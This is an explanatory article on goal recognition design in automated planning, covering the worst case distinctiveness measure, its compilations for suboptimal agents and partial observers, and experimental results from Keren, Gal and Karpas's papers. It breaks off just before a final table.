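# Goal recognition design for suboptimal agents and partial observers: the extensions by Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas

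## What does goal recognition design measure, and what did the first model assume?

Goal recognition design is part of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to compute sequences of actions that reach a goal. A designer examines an environment before anyone acts in it and changes it so that an observer can tell an agent's goal as early as possible. The usual example is an airport terminal. Passengers enter through one entrance and walk to either the domestic or the international gates, and security staff want to know early where each passenger is heading. A well-placed barrier can make the two groups separate at the entrance instead of at the far wall.

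Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) posed the problem in *Goal Recognition Design*, a paper at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. Sarah Keren and Avigdor Gal were then at the Technion in Haifa, and Erez Karpas was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Keren earned a doctorate at the Technion under Gal and Karpas, according to the Technion's *Dr. Sarah Keren Joins CS* (2021). The three relaxed the first model's assumptions in three more conference papers. The AAAI 2015 paper allowed agents to follow suboptimal plans, the AAAI 2016 paper hid some actions from the observer, and the IJCAI 2016 paper allowed the observer to mistake one action for another. Their journal article, *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019), then combined the results in a single framework.

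Goal recognition means watching a passenger and inferring the destination from the steps so far, while the passenger is still walking. Keren and Yeoh (2019), in a tutorial also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, call this online work and design offline work. The designer has no record of steps to interpret and must allow for every sequence of steps an agent might take. Design is useful because if two passengers with different destinations have so far walked exactly the same way, no recognition method can tell them apart from their steps alone, and only a change to the building can make them distinguishable.

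### Plans, paths and the worst case

The first model describes the world in STRIPS, a planning notation from the early 1970s. A STRIPS problem has five parts: a set *F* of facts that can be true or false, an initial state *I*, a set *A* of actions, a goal *G*, and a function *C* that gives each action a cost. The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start, and the goal lists those that must hold at the end. Each action has three lists of facts: the preconditions that must hold before the agent can perform it, an add list of facts it makes true, and a delete list of facts it makes false. Performing action *a* in state *s* therefore produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

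For example, the preconditions for a step from one cell of a floor to the next are that the agent is in the first cell and that the two cells connect. The action adds the fact that the agent is in the second cell and deletes the fact that it is in the first.

A plan is a full sequence of actions from the initial state to the goal, and a path is any opening part of a plan. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. In the 2014 model, every action had a cost of 1, so the lowest-cost plans were the shortest. A goal recognition design problem has the same facts, initial state and actions as an ordinary planning problem, but it has two or more possible goals instead of one.

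Which plans should the observer reckon with? The 2019 article speaks of legal plans, meaning those an agent might follow under the model's assumptions about its behaviour. In the 2014 model the legal plans to a goal are exactly the optimal ones. A path is non-distinctive if it opens an optimal plan to one goal and also an optimal plan to a different goal, so that an observer who has seen the path still cannot say which goal the agent has. The worst case distinctiveness of a model, or wcd, is the length of its longest non-distinctive path:

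wcd = max { |π| : π is a non-distinctive path }

A lower wcd is better for the observer. Any opening part of a non-distinctive path is also non-distinctive, so a path that has stopped being ambiguous stays unambiguous. Keren and colleagues conclude that after more than wcd observed actions, at most one goal still fits. This guarantee assumes that the observer keeps a goal as a candidate as long as some legal plan for it fits what the agent has done. Ramírez and Geffner proposed a recogniser in 2010 that instead picks the goal for which the observed steps add the least to the plan's cost, and Keren and colleagues (2019) point out that under such a rule a clear path can become ambiguous again.

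The airport is modeled as a five-by-five grid. The agent starts at S, in the middle of the bottom row, and may step up, down, left or right. The goals are the two top corners.

```
G0  .   .   .   G1
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   S   .   .
```

Each goal lies four steps up and two steps sideways, so an optimal plan for either takes six steps. An agent heading for either corner can walk straight up for four steps and still be on an optimal plan. It then has to turn at the top wall, which reveals its goal, so the wcd is 4.

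Blocking the upward step out of the start cell forces the agent to move left or right first. An optimal agent that steps left must be heading for the left corner, because reaching the right corner that way would take 8 moves. The wcd falls to 0, the lowest possible value, and both goals can still be reached in 6 moves.

The wcd measures the worst case, and the typical case can be quite different. The original grid has 15 optimal plans to each corner, one for every way of ordering four upward and two sideways steps. Only one of the 15 keeps the goal hidden for four steps, while five reveal it with the first. An agent that picked among them at random would keep its goal hidden for 1.3 steps on average. The barrier also leaves only five of the 15 optimal plans to each corner, a restriction that path costs do not reflect.

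### Finding the wcd with two imaginary agents

One can list and compare the optimal plans on a small grid, but larger problems have far too many. Keren, Gal and Karpas first tried a breadth-first search that extends paths and drops each one as soon as it becomes distinctive, but this search has to solve new planning problems for every path it examines. Their better method, latest-split, compiles the whole question into one ordinary planning problem that an existing planner can solve.

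For a pair of goals, the compiled problem contains two imaginary agents, one for each goal, which begin in the same state. Every fact has two copies, one per agent. At first the agents can only make joint moves, in which both do the same thing. A special zero-cost action, DoSplit, permanently ends this phase. The agents then move separately, with the first reaching its goal before the second moves. Fixing this order does not affect the answer, and it means the planner does not have to compare the many ways of interleaving two independent sequences of actions.

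This works because a joint move costs 2*C*(*a*) − ε, where ε is a small discount, while two separate moves together cost 2*C*(*a*). A planner that minimises total cost will therefore delay DoSplit as long as possible, and the number of joint moves before DoSplit is the wcd of the two goals.

The tutorial by Keren and Yeoh contains code for this grid, which gives a separate move a weight of 10,000 and a joint move a weight of 19,980. If the agents split at once, they make twelve separate moves, for a total of 120,000. Each joint step saves 20, so taking four joint steps up to the top wall lowers the total to 119,920. A fifth joint step, to the left, would save another 20, but the agent heading for the right corner would need two extra moves, which add 20,000. The joint plan with the lowest total therefore separates after four steps, which is the right answer.

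The discount has to be tiny because a large one would make the planner choose detours. Suppose that in another building, one agent could take a route one step longer than necessary, and this let the pair walk ten more steps together. If each move costs 1 and the discount is 0.2 per shared step, the detour adds 1 to the cost but saves 2 in discounts. The planner would choose it and report a shared path that no optimal agent would take. The discounts must therefore add up to less than 1, the cost of the smallest possible detour. Keren and colleagues note that a shared path cannot be longer than the cheapest plan to the nearer of the two goals, so they require the discount per step, ε, to be smaller than 1 divided by the cost of the second most expensive goal in the model. For the grid, that means less than 1/6. The tutorial's code uses 0.002 (20/10,000).

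With more than two goals, latest-split runs once for each pair and keeps the largest result. The 2014 paper compared it with the breadth-first search on 710 problems from four standard planning domains. On average, latest-split was about fifty times faster in grid navigation and 24 times faster in a block-stacking domain, but only about twice as fast in logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

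### Choosing which actions to remove

In the first model, the designer can only remove actions. The designer looks for the smallest set of removals that brings the wcd as low as possible. To protect the people who use the place, the removals must not raise the minimum cost of reaching any goal.

A simple search tries sets of removals in order of size. It starts with the unchanged model, then tries each removal on its own, then every pair, and so on, recomputing the wcd and the goal costs each time. It stops when it reaches a wcd of 0 or runs out of sets. Because it tries smaller sets first, it never removes more than it needs to. But the number of sets grows very quickly. The little grid has 80 possible moves, and so 3,160 pairs.

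Latest-split returns two complete plans that share the longest ambiguous opening, and these plans can narrow the search for actions to remove with little extra computation. As long as no goal's optimal cost increases, removing actions can only eliminate optimal plans, so the wcd cannot rise. It cannot fall either if both of the returned plans survive, so the search only needs to try removing actions on those two plans. In the grid there are eight such actions: four upward steps in the middle column and two sideways steps towards each corner. Removing a single upward step gives a wcd of 0, 1, 2 or 3, in order from the lowest step to the highest, and removing any one of the sideways steps gives 3. Keren and colleagues (2019) later proved that this pruned search still finds a best solution when the goal costs have to stay fixed and the designer has a limited number of changes.

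In the 2014 tests, which allowed half an hour per problem, the pruned search completed 95% of the grid navigation problems and the exhaustive search completed 9%. For block-stacking, the figures were 63% and 11%. The pruned search lowered the wcd in 47% of the problems in the most favourable domain, 21% of the grid navigation problems and only 9% of the block-stacking ones. It finished nearly all the grid problems, so the time limit does not explain the low figure there. Most of those grids had no removal that would lower the wcd without lengthening the shortest route to some goal. The reductions it did find were often large relative to the changes made, averaging about three and a half steps in three of the four domains.

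Others have since solved the same model faster. Son, Sabuncu and colleagues (2016), in *Solving Goal Recognition Design using ASP*, used answer set programming, in which one writes rules that a solution must satisfy and leaves the search to a general solver. In a 2019 comparison by Keren, Gal and Karpas, this method calculated the wcd in up to 30% less time than latest-split. Son and colleagues had reported speedups of up to three orders of magnitude, but these were over the pruned search for removals, not the wcd calculation alone. On the largest problem in one grid domain, their best encoding took 33 seconds, compared with 2,661 for the pruned search. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, first computed a library of good plans and then considered only the actions in it, which also beat the 2014 method by orders of magnitude.

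### Three assumptions

Keren and colleagues state openly that their first model rests on three assumptions, and that they made them to keep it simple.

The first model, from 2014, assumes that agents act optimally. A passenger who stops for coffee on the way to the gate violates this assumption, and so does a thief who deliberately walks towards the wrong exit first. The barrier in the grid works only because a step to the left rules out the right corner, which is true only for agents who never waste a step. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) reports that existing methods still often assume agents are optimal or nearly so. The 2014 model also assumes that agents pay no attention to the observer, which fits most travellers but not the thief.

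The model assumes full observability for both the agent and the observer, but real terminals have corridors without cameras, and cameras fail. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in a 2020 survey also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, stress how much changes when the observer's view is incomplete. An observer who sees everything fails to recognise a goal only while the agent's behaviour fits several goals, whereas gaps in coverage can leave a goal unrecognised even after the agent does something that only one goal would explain.

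Finally, the first model assumes that actions have certain outcomes. In practice, a delivery robot on a wet floor may try to go forward and slide sideways. The 2020 survey uses a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in some neighbouring cell. An agent that wants the left corner might then slip to the right on its first move, so the single barrier no longer ensures that the first move reveals the goal.

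## How long can an agent hide its goal if it may take detours?

A passenger who stops for coffee still reaches the gate, but not by an optimal plan, so the 2014 model leaves such passengers out. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, brought them in by giving each goal a diversion budget. This is the extra cost, beyond the cheapest plan, that an agent may spend on the way. If C*(g) is the cost of the cheapest plan to goal g, and b is the budget for that goal, then a plan π to g is legal when

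C(π) ≤ C*(g) + b

The definition of the wcd stays the same, and only the set of legal plans grows. If every budget is 0, the model is identical to the 2014 one. To check whether g is still a candidate, an observer adds the cost of the path so far to the lowest cost of reaching g from the agent's current position, and compares the sum with the limit.

Keren and colleagues had in mind both travellers who do not know the building well and walk a little further than they need to, and deceivers who must arrive on time but have some slack. The same budget applies to both. It caps the cost of a plan but does not specify which of the plans under the cap an agent is likely to choose, so a pointless detour counts as much as a sensible one. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* keeps the wcd but allows any model of how agents behave. Its experiments with human participants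 confirmed that the redesigned environments made people's goals easier to recognise.

The wcd can never fall if every goal's budget stays the same or grows. Every plan that was within its limit is still within it, so the longest non-distinctive path is still the start of legal plans to two goals. The wcd for optimal agents is therefore a lower bound on the wcd for agents with any budgets.

### A budget of two in the airport

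On the five-by-five floor, the shortest plan to either top corner takes 6 steps, so a budget of 2 for both goals allows plans of up to 8 steps. An agent can step left out of the start cell, step back, and then walk straight up to the top wall. It reaches the wall after 6 steps and is then 2 steps from either corner. The wcd is therefore at least 6, compared with 4 for optimal agents.

No path can hide the goal for more than 6 steps. The corners are four steps apart, so the distances from any cell to the two corners add up to at least 4. If an agent has taken n steps and can still reach either corner within 8 steps in total, then 2n + 4 ≤ 16, so n is at most 6. In the introduction to their 2019 article, Keren and colleagues also give a wcd of 6 for a budget of 2. They write later that raising the wcd by 2 takes a budget of 4, but the count here supports a budget of 2.

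The 2015 paper also covers a special case, bounded deception, in which only agents with one particular goal have a budget for detours. This goal is the "point of interest", for example a vault that a thief might be heading for. Agents with any other goal act optimally. The thief hides by starting out as if on an optimal plan to another goal, then turns towards the vault while the budget still covers the detour.

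Suppose the right corner is the point of interest and has a budget of 2. The thief walks up four steps and then one step left, as an honest passenger bound for the left corner might. The right corner is now three steps away, for a total of 8. One more step to the left would bring the total to 10, which is over budget, so the wcd is 5. With a budget of 4, the thief could walk all the way to the left corner before crossing to the right one. Keren and colleagues use this last example in their 2020 survey to argue for a longer barrier.

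The single barrier in front of the start cell, which was enough for optimal agents, does not help against a budget of 2. It forces the agent to step left or right, but the agent can go left, up, right, and then up three more times, reaching the middle of the top wall after six steps, as before. A wall that fills the whole middle column above the start cell works much better, and both shortest routes still take six steps.

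| Floor plan | wcd, optimal agents | wcd, budget 2 for one goal | wcd, budget 2 for both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Single barrier | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Wall up the whole middle column | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last 2 in the table comes from an agent that steps out of the start cell and back. It has then used up its budget but can still reach either corner. Keren and colleagues write that three barriers bring the wcd to 0 for agents with a budget of 2. That can only be right if agents never retrace a step or the designer installs one-way doors.

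### Pacing up and down

Stepping out and back works in any environment where an agent can leave its starting position and return. Putting one such detour before the longest non-distinctive path adds two steps to that path and to both plans that begin with it. Adding 2 to every budget therefore raises the wcd by at least 2, even if the agent uses the extra steps only for this detour.

This makes the wcd harder to interpret than it was for optimal agents, which get closer to their goal with every step. In the open airport, the longest ambiguous path ends in the middle of the top wall, two steps from each corner, whether the agent is optimal or has a budget of 2. The agent with the budget hides its goal for longer but gets no closer to it than the optimal agent does.

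The detour budget also hurts the observer, as a shorter path shows more clearly. After four steps up and one to the left, an agent could still be going to either corner, and it may be only one step from its goal. An optimal agent is always at least two steps from its goal while its destination is ambiguous.

Under bounded deception, the thief cannot pace back and forth, because it has to follow an optimal plan to some other goal, and such a plan has no wasted steps. It therefore cannot hide its goal for longer than the length of that plan. In the airport, the wcd under bounded deception stops rising at 6, however large the budget.

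In 2019 Keren and colleagues measured the average wcd for budgets of 0 to 3 with an observer who sees every action. The planner solved every problem in these seven domains, where each action costs 1:

| Domain | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| IPC-Grid+ (a grid with keys and locks) | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Block-stacking | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
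| Logistics | 0 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Depots | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

In the grid navigation row, the values change only at even budgets because every detour adds an even number of moves. If one colours the grid like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's cell, so all routes between two given cells have even lengths or all have odd lengths. A budget of 1 therefore allows no more detours than a budget of 0, and a budget of 3 no more than a budget of 2.

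The rise from 10.1 to 12.1 is also exactly the minimum that pacing guarantees. If agents in these test grids can retrace their steps, the wcd must have risen by at least 2 in every problem, so an average rise of 2.0 means that it rose by more in hardly any of them. Pacing may therefore account for all the extra ambiguity in this domain.

In Depots, by contrast, where trucks and hoists move crates, a single unit of budget raises the average wcd from 1.2 to 4.5, even though it is too little for a step out and back. This small slack lets agents with different goals share several actions that optimal agents would not. The first increase is even larger in Logistics, but the starting value of 0 is doubtful, because Keren and colleagues also report that removing actions lowered the wcd in 53% of the Logistics problems with optimal agents and a full view. That would be impossible if the wcd was already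 0.

### Giving the planner a clock

Latest-split, the 2014 method with two imaginary agents and a small discount for joint moves, cannot handle budgets. It keeps its agents on legal plans only by minimizing cost, which restricts them to optimal plans. The discount is far too small to offset a two-step detour, so the method would return a wcd of 4 for the open airport whatever the budget.

The 2015 solution, timed-latest-split, makes each agent use its whole allowance. Running it requires first solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal g to find C*(g). The compiled problem keeps the joint moves, DoSplit and the separate moves of latest-split, and adds clocks that work as follows.

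1. Each agent has its own clock, which is a chain of facts for time 0, time 1 and so on up to C*(g) + b.
2. Both clocks start at time 0. A joint action moves both forward by one tick and costs 2 − ε.
3. After DoSplit, each separate action costs 1 and moves only the acting agent's clock, by one tick.
4. An agent that reaches its goal early idles until its clock runs out. Each idle action also costs 1 and takes one tick.
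5. The problem is solved when both agents are at their goals and both clocks show their final times.

Every solution now contains the same number of ticks and so has the same cost before discounts. Only joint actions lower the total, so the lowest-cost solution has the longest shared path. In the open airport with a budget of 2 for both goals, each clock has eight ticks. If the agents walk straight up, split after four steps and idle at the end, the total is 16 − 4ε. If they spend two ticks pacing first, they share six steps and the total falls to 16 − 6ε. The planner picks the second plan and returns the correct wcd of 6.

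Keren and colleagues also keep an upper bound on the discount, ε. With two goals, ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the shorter of the two time limits, which is 1/8 in this example. When both agents have a time limit, the bound is only a precaution, because neither can exceed its limit however large the discount. The bound matters more in the version for bounded deception, where only the deceiver has a time limit and only cost keeps the honest agent to an optimal plan.

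A second compilation, sync-latest-split, uses one clock for both agents. This works because the agents take turns, but it requires them to take the same number of actions. If their limits differ, the compilation raises the cost of one goal until the limits match. Both compilations handle more than two goals pair by pair, as latest-split does.

The clocks can also handle actions with unequal costs. In the 2019 version, an action that costs c moves the clock forward by c ticks. Keren and colleagues warn that this scales badly when a problem has many different costs.

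### Run times and redesigns

For the 2015 experiments, Keren and colleagues used 72 problems from grid navigation, 40 from IPC-Grid+, 57 from block-stacking and 40 from logistics, each with one pair of goals. They had to simplify the logistics problems because none of the methods could solve the original ones in time. Budgets ran from 1 to 7, except in logistics, where the planner could not handle more than 3. Each calculation had a 30-minute limit.

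The wcd rose steadily with the budget in all four domains. It was consistently higher when both goals had a budget than under bounded deception, where fewer plans are legal.

In a separate test of which actions to remove, the designer could remove up to four, each agent had a budget of 4, and each search could run for up to an hour. In logistics, the budget and the number of removals were both 2. The table gives average run times for calculating wcd with budgets for both goals, followed by the results of the removal test. The share of problems solved is in brackets after each run time.

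| Domain | timed-latest-split | sync-latest-split | Problems improved by removals | Average drop in wcd | Searches completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 4.0 s (100%) | 1.2 s (100%) | 42% | 1.67 | 58% |
| IPC-Grid+ | 29.9 s (100%) | 616.2 s (84%) | 61% | 2.78 | 24% |
| Logistics | 682.5 s (70%) | 480.3 s (98%) | 87% | 4.51 | 40% |
| Block-stacking | 377.1 s (80%) | 830 s (30%) | 35% | 1.3 | 23% |

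The compilation with a single clock was faster in grid navigation and logistics, while the one with separate clocks was about twenty times faster in IPC-Grid+ and solved far more of the block-stacking problems. Keren and colleagues could not explain the difference and left it for later work.

The clocks slow the computation even when there is no budget to track. For optimal agents in block-stacking, latest-split took 1.1 seconds on average, while timed-latest-split took about 200 seconds to find the same value. In logistics, the figures were 0.7 and 373 seconds. Tailoring the methods to bounded deception cut sync-latest-split's average time in IPC-Grid+ from 79 to 23 seconds but made almost no difference to timed-latest-split.

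Removing actions improved between 35% and 87% of the problems, depending on the domain. These shares could be too low because most searches outside grid navigation ran out of time before trying every combination. The share for grid navigation is twice the 21% found in the 2014 tests with optimal agents, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of tests used different selections of problems.

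### When removing an action makes things worse

According to a theorem in the 2015 paper, removing an action can never raise the wcd. The proof relies on the fact that a removal cannot create new plans, but a removal can make existing plans legal. The limit for a goal is C*(g) + b. If the removal eliminates every optimal plan, C*(g) rises and the limit rises with it, so plans that exceeded the old limit can become legal.

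This can happen in a small terminal. Gate A has a side door one step from the entrance. A three-step corridor also leads from the entrance to a hall, and gates A and B are each one step from the hall. Nobody comes back out through a gate, and each goal has a budget of 1.

While the side door is open, the shortest plan to A takes 1 step and its limit is 2. The corridor route to A takes 4 steps, which is over the limit, and stepping into the corridor and back before using the side door takes 3. The first step therefore reveals the goal, and the wcd is 0. If the designer locks the side door, the shortest plan to A takes 4 steps and the limit becomes 5. Passengers for both gates now take the same route along the whole corridor, and the wcd is 3.

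In the 2014 paper, Keren and colleagues had already excluded such cases by accepting only removals that left the minimum cost of reaching each goal unchanged. They reused that procedure in the 2015 experiments, so the gap probably affects the theorem but not the reported reductions.

In 2019 Keren and colleagues added to the theorem the missing condition that a redesign must not raise the highest cost allowed for a legal plan to any goal. The proof then works because any plan that is legal after the removal was also possible before it, at a cost within the old limit, and so was already legal. No new non-distinctive path can appear, so the wcd cannot rise.

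The 2015 theorem would also hold if each limit were a deadline, such as a departure time, that stayed the same when the building changed. Such a deadline may describe a passenger with a flight to catch better than a limit based on the shortest route. But removing an action could then leave a goal with no legal plan. In the small terminal, locking the side door would put gate A four steps away from passengers who have time for only two.

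## How long can it hide if the observer misses or confuses its actions?

In a terminal with a few broken cameras, an agent can hide its goal without taking a detour if it makes its revealing move where nobody sees it. In *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (AAAI 2016), Keren, Gal and Karpas modeled this by splitting actions into those the observer always sees and those it never sees.

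The observable projection of a path is the path with its unseen actions deleted. If an agent performs a, b, c and d, and the observer cannot see b or d, the projection is a, c. The projection does not mark the gaps, so the observer cannot tell whether the agent took an unseen action or stood still. Keren and colleagues compare this to location-tracking systems, which treat a person's last known position as the current one.

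A path is now non-distinctive if its projection fits legal plans to more than one goal. With op(π) for the projection of a legal path π, the new measure is

wcd = max { |π| : op(π) fits more than one goal }

The length |π| still counts every action, seen or unseen. If the observer sees everything, op(π) equals π, and the definition is the same as before.

### A truck with covered loading bays

The AAAI paper illustrates this with a delivery truck. The truck starts at location 1, where packages A and B are waiting, and package C is at location 2. The driver follows an optimal plan to one of two goals:

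- **Goal 0** (A to location 2, B and C to location 3): load A, load B, drive to 2, load C, unload A, drive to 3, unload B, unload C.
- **Goal 1** (A to location 3, C to location 1): load A, drive to 2, load C, drive to 3, unload A, drive to 1, unload C.

With everything visible, the wcd is 1. Both plans can start by loading A, and the next action reveals the goal.

Now suppose that roofs hide all loading and unloading. The observer sees the truck drive to location 2 and then to location 3, which fits both goals. Only the drive back to location 1 reveals Goal 1. A driver with Goal 1 can perform five actions before revealing it, while a driver with Goal 0 can complete all eight without revealing it. The model's wcd is the larger value, 8.

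When the observer sees every action, the two goals of a pair always have the same value, because an ambiguous path is the same sequence of actions for both. When some actions are hidden, two paths of different lengths can have the same projection, so each goal needs its own calculation. In the airport, the two values differ if the cell just to the right of the middle of the top wall has no camera. An agent heading for the right corner can walk up four steps and take a fifth step unseen, while one heading for the left corner reveals its goal on the fifth step.

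A single sensor that detects the loading of package B brings the truck's wcd back down to 1. If the observer sees B being loaded, the goal is Goal 0, and if the truck leaves without B, it is Goal 1. Removing actions would not help, because every useful removal makes one of the goals harder to reach.

In 2019 Keren and colleagues proved that the earlier guarantee still holds, so only one goal fits once the observer has registered more than wcd actions. But the observer may never register that many. In the example with the roofs, the guarantee requires nine observations, and neither plan produces more than three.

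### Rewarding one agent for hidden actions

The original compilation, latest-split, cannot handle the truck because its two imaginary agents must take exactly the same actions until they separate. The AAAI paper replaces it with latest-expose, in which either agent can also perform a hidden action alone without ending the shared phase. DoExpose ends that phase, as DoSplit did in latest-split.

A joint action costs 2 − ε. A hidden action that the first agent performs alone before DoExpose costs 1 − ε, while the same action by the second agent costs 1. The lowest-cost solution is therefore the one in which the first agent performs the most actions before DoExpose.

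When the first agent has Goal 0, it shares four actions with its partner (load A, drive to 2, load C, drive to 3) and performs four hidden actions alone, for a total of 15 − 8ε. When the agents swap goals, the total is 15 − 5ε. The discounts of 8ε and 5ε give the values 8 and 5, and the planner has to run once for each order of the goals.

Discounting both agents' hidden actions would give wrong answers. Suppose that in one solution the first agent performs three hidden actions and its partner none, while in another each performs two. The planner would choose the second solution because it has four discounts instead of three, and would report a path of two actions when the longest has three.

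The AAAI paper's limit on ε is slightly too loose. It requires ε to be less than 1 divided by the cost limit of the cheaper goal, which was safe when ambiguous paths could not be longer than that cost limit. In the truck example, this allows any ε below 1/7, but the first agent can collect eight discounts, which could total more than the cost of a one-step detour. The later versions use a safe limit.

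### Random gaps and deliberate ones

For their experiments, Keren and colleagues hid a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the actions in four domains. The agents were optimal. The average wcd was as follows:

| Domain | Nothing hidden | 5% hidden | 10% hidden | 20% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.36 | 10.41 | 10.46 | 11.1 |
| IPC-Grid+ | 3.45 | 3.55 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Block-stacking | 2.06 | 2.12 | 2.14 | 2.82 |
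| Logistics | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.78 | 4.1 |

Hiding actions at random had little effect until a fifth of them were hidden. Which actions are hidden matters more. In a separate set of logistics problems, built by hand to resemble the truck example, hiding all loading and unloading raised the average from 3.77 to 4.87.

The averages cover only the problems that the planner solved within 30 minutes. In the logistics row, the share solved fell from 60% with nothing hidden to 20% with a fifth of the actions hidden. With nothing hidden, latest-split solved 90% of the same problems and gave an average of 3.51 instead of 3.71. Both methods calculate the same quantity in that case, so the difference must come from which problems each one solved. That difference is larger than the apparent effect of hiding 10% of the actions.

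The designer could then make up to four changes, either removing actions or adding sensors that reveal hidden ones:

| Problems | Before | Removals only | Sensors only | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, 10% hidden | 10.46 | 9.76 | 10.36 | 9.34 |
| IPC-Grid+, 10% hidden | 3.67 | 1.87 | 2.93 | 1.75 |
| Block-stacking, 10% hidden | 2.14 | 1.64 | 2.1 | 1.58 |
| Logistics, 10% hidden | 3.78 | 3.42 | 3.51 | 3.26 |
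| Logistics, built by hand | 4.87 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.34 |

Keren and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of change works best, but they also report that the solutions to individual problems used only one kind. The advantage of the shared budget therefore came from picking the better kind for each problem. Since a shared budget of four allows four removals or four sensors, it cannot do worse than either option alone if the search finishes.

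Sensors alone can never lower a problem's wcd below its value with everything visible. In grid navigation, they brought the average back to its fully visible value of 10.36, and in the hand-built problems they came close. For IPC-Grid+, the average with sensors was 2.93, well below the 3.45 with everything visible, so those two averages probably cover different sets of problems.

### When one action looks like another

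A poor camera may register a movement but not show which way the person went. *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, IJCAI 2016) covered such cases with a more general sensor model. Each action has a set of observation tokens, and the observer registers one of them when an agent performs the action. The empty token means the observer registers nothing. Coarse sensors give several actions the same token, and noisy sensors give one action several possible tokens.

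A path can now have many projections, one for each combination of tokens. It counts as non-distinctive if at least one projection fits another goal. The wcd is therefore a worst case over both the sensors' output and the agent's route.

This definition ignores how likely each token is. Suppose every camera in the airport misses one step in a million. Every path then has a possible projection with nothing in it, which fits both corners. The wcd for optimal agents is therefore 6, the length of the whole plan, as it would be with no cameras. Ignoring likelihood keeps the calculation an ordinary planning problem, because the planner can choose any possible token.

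The compilation for this model, common-declare, separates performing an action from declaring its token. After an agent performs an action, the planner picks one of the action's possible tokens, which the agent must declare before it can act again. If both agents have the same token waiting, they can declare it together, even if they performed different actions. An agent can declare an empty token alone without revealing anything. The first time either agent declares any other token alone, the shared phase ends permanently. The wcd for the first agent's goal is the number of actions that agent has performed by then, excluding the one that exposed it.

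In the airport with the missing camera, both agents walk up four steps and declare each one jointly. If the first agent is going to the right corner, it then steps right unseen and declares an empty token. Its sixth step produces a token that its partner cannot match, so the value is 5.

The costs printed in the IJCAI paper can produce a wrong answer. The first agent's cost is 0 for declaring an empty token, ε/2 for declaring a token jointly and ε for declaring one alone, so the discount for an unseen action is twice that for a jointly declared one. Suppose two ten-action plans reach the same goal. The first has three unseen actions before exposure, the second has five jointly declared ones, and the observer sees all the remaining actions. The declarations cost 7ε in the first plan and 7.5ε in the second, so the planner picks the first and reports 3 when the correct answer is 5. The 2019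 version fixes this by giving unseen and jointly declared actions the same discount.

For the tests, Keren and colleagues built several sensor models by hand. In the logistics domain, they first hid some loading and unloading actions from the observer. They then also limited what the observer learned about each remaining action to either the object involved (such as which truck) or the type of action (such as driving). In the noisy version, the observer could receive either one.

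| Domain | Full view | Some actions hidden | Object only | Type only | Either token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 13 | 13 |
| Block-stacking | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In logistics, the average wcd barely changed when the observer learned only which object was involved, but it rose from 1 to 13 when the observer learned only the type of action. Deliveries to different places involve similar types of action, so knowing the type reveals little about the goal. The noisy version gives the same wcd as the less informative of its two tokens, since in the worst case that token appears every time. In grid navigation, where the coarse sensors merged groups of four cells, the average rose only from 2.8 to 3.09. The logistics averages cover between 70% and 90% of just 20 problems.

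### Better sensors, and agents who prefer worse ones

As the IJCAI paper defines it, a sensor refinement cannot let an action go unseen if it was always seen before, or let two actions share a token if they did not share one before. Keren and colleagues proved that a refinement never raises the wcd, because the agents' legal plans stay the same and the new sensors can confuse two paths only if the old ones could. Removing an action is also guaranteed not to raise the wcd, but only if the removal raises no goal's cost limit.

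The IJCAI paper considers an agent who wants privacy and so benefits from a high wcd. Its example is a phone user who can turn off GPS, so that the observer sees only which mobile network cell the phone is in. The user can compare the wcd with GPS on and off and decide whether the extra privacy is worth less accurate navigation. The planner also returns a path that could keep the user's goal hidden longest.

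A user who wants to hide their goal should look at the value for that goal, which for the truck driver with Goal 1 is 5, not 8. With noisy sensors, even that value is only an upper limit, because it assumes the readings least helpful to the observer. A single clear reading can reveal the goal much earlier.

### Redesign with weak sensors

In an example from the 2019 article, a sensor and a restriction on actions work well together. A robot rearranges blocks into one of two configurations, while the observer can only hear that the gripper is doing something. The observer can therefore tell the goals apart only by counting actions, and the wcd is 3. A sensor on one block lowers the wcd to 1. If the designer also allows the gripper only to open wider, the robot has to lift the blocks in order of width. Its first action then reveals the goal, and the wcd is 0.

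Keren and colleagues also repeated the redesign tests with up to four changes, optimal agents and new random sets of hidden actions. Adding sensors lowered the wcd in 79% of the logistics problems, while removing actions lowered it in 50%. In intrusion detection, sensors helped in 71% of the problems and removals in none. Allowing every kind of change did no better on average than sensors alone in seven of the eight domains. Removals had usually done more in the AAAI tests, but the hidden actions in those tests had raised the wcd only slightly, so adding sensors could not lower it much.

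The 2019 search also applies the 2014 method's pruning to sensors. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2018) had shown in *Strong Stubborn Sets for Efficient Goal Recognition Design* that this pruning is safe for a broad class of changes. With noisy sensors, the pruned search completed 288 grid navigation problems, compared with 232 for the exhaustive search.

### Weak sensors and detours together

The 2019 article also gives agents a diversion budget while weakening the observer's sensors. The table shows the average wcd for budgets of 0 and 3, with the share of problems solved in brackets. "Coarse" means different actions can share a token, and "noisy" means each visible action can also produce either of two tokens. The hidden actions remain hidden in both settings.

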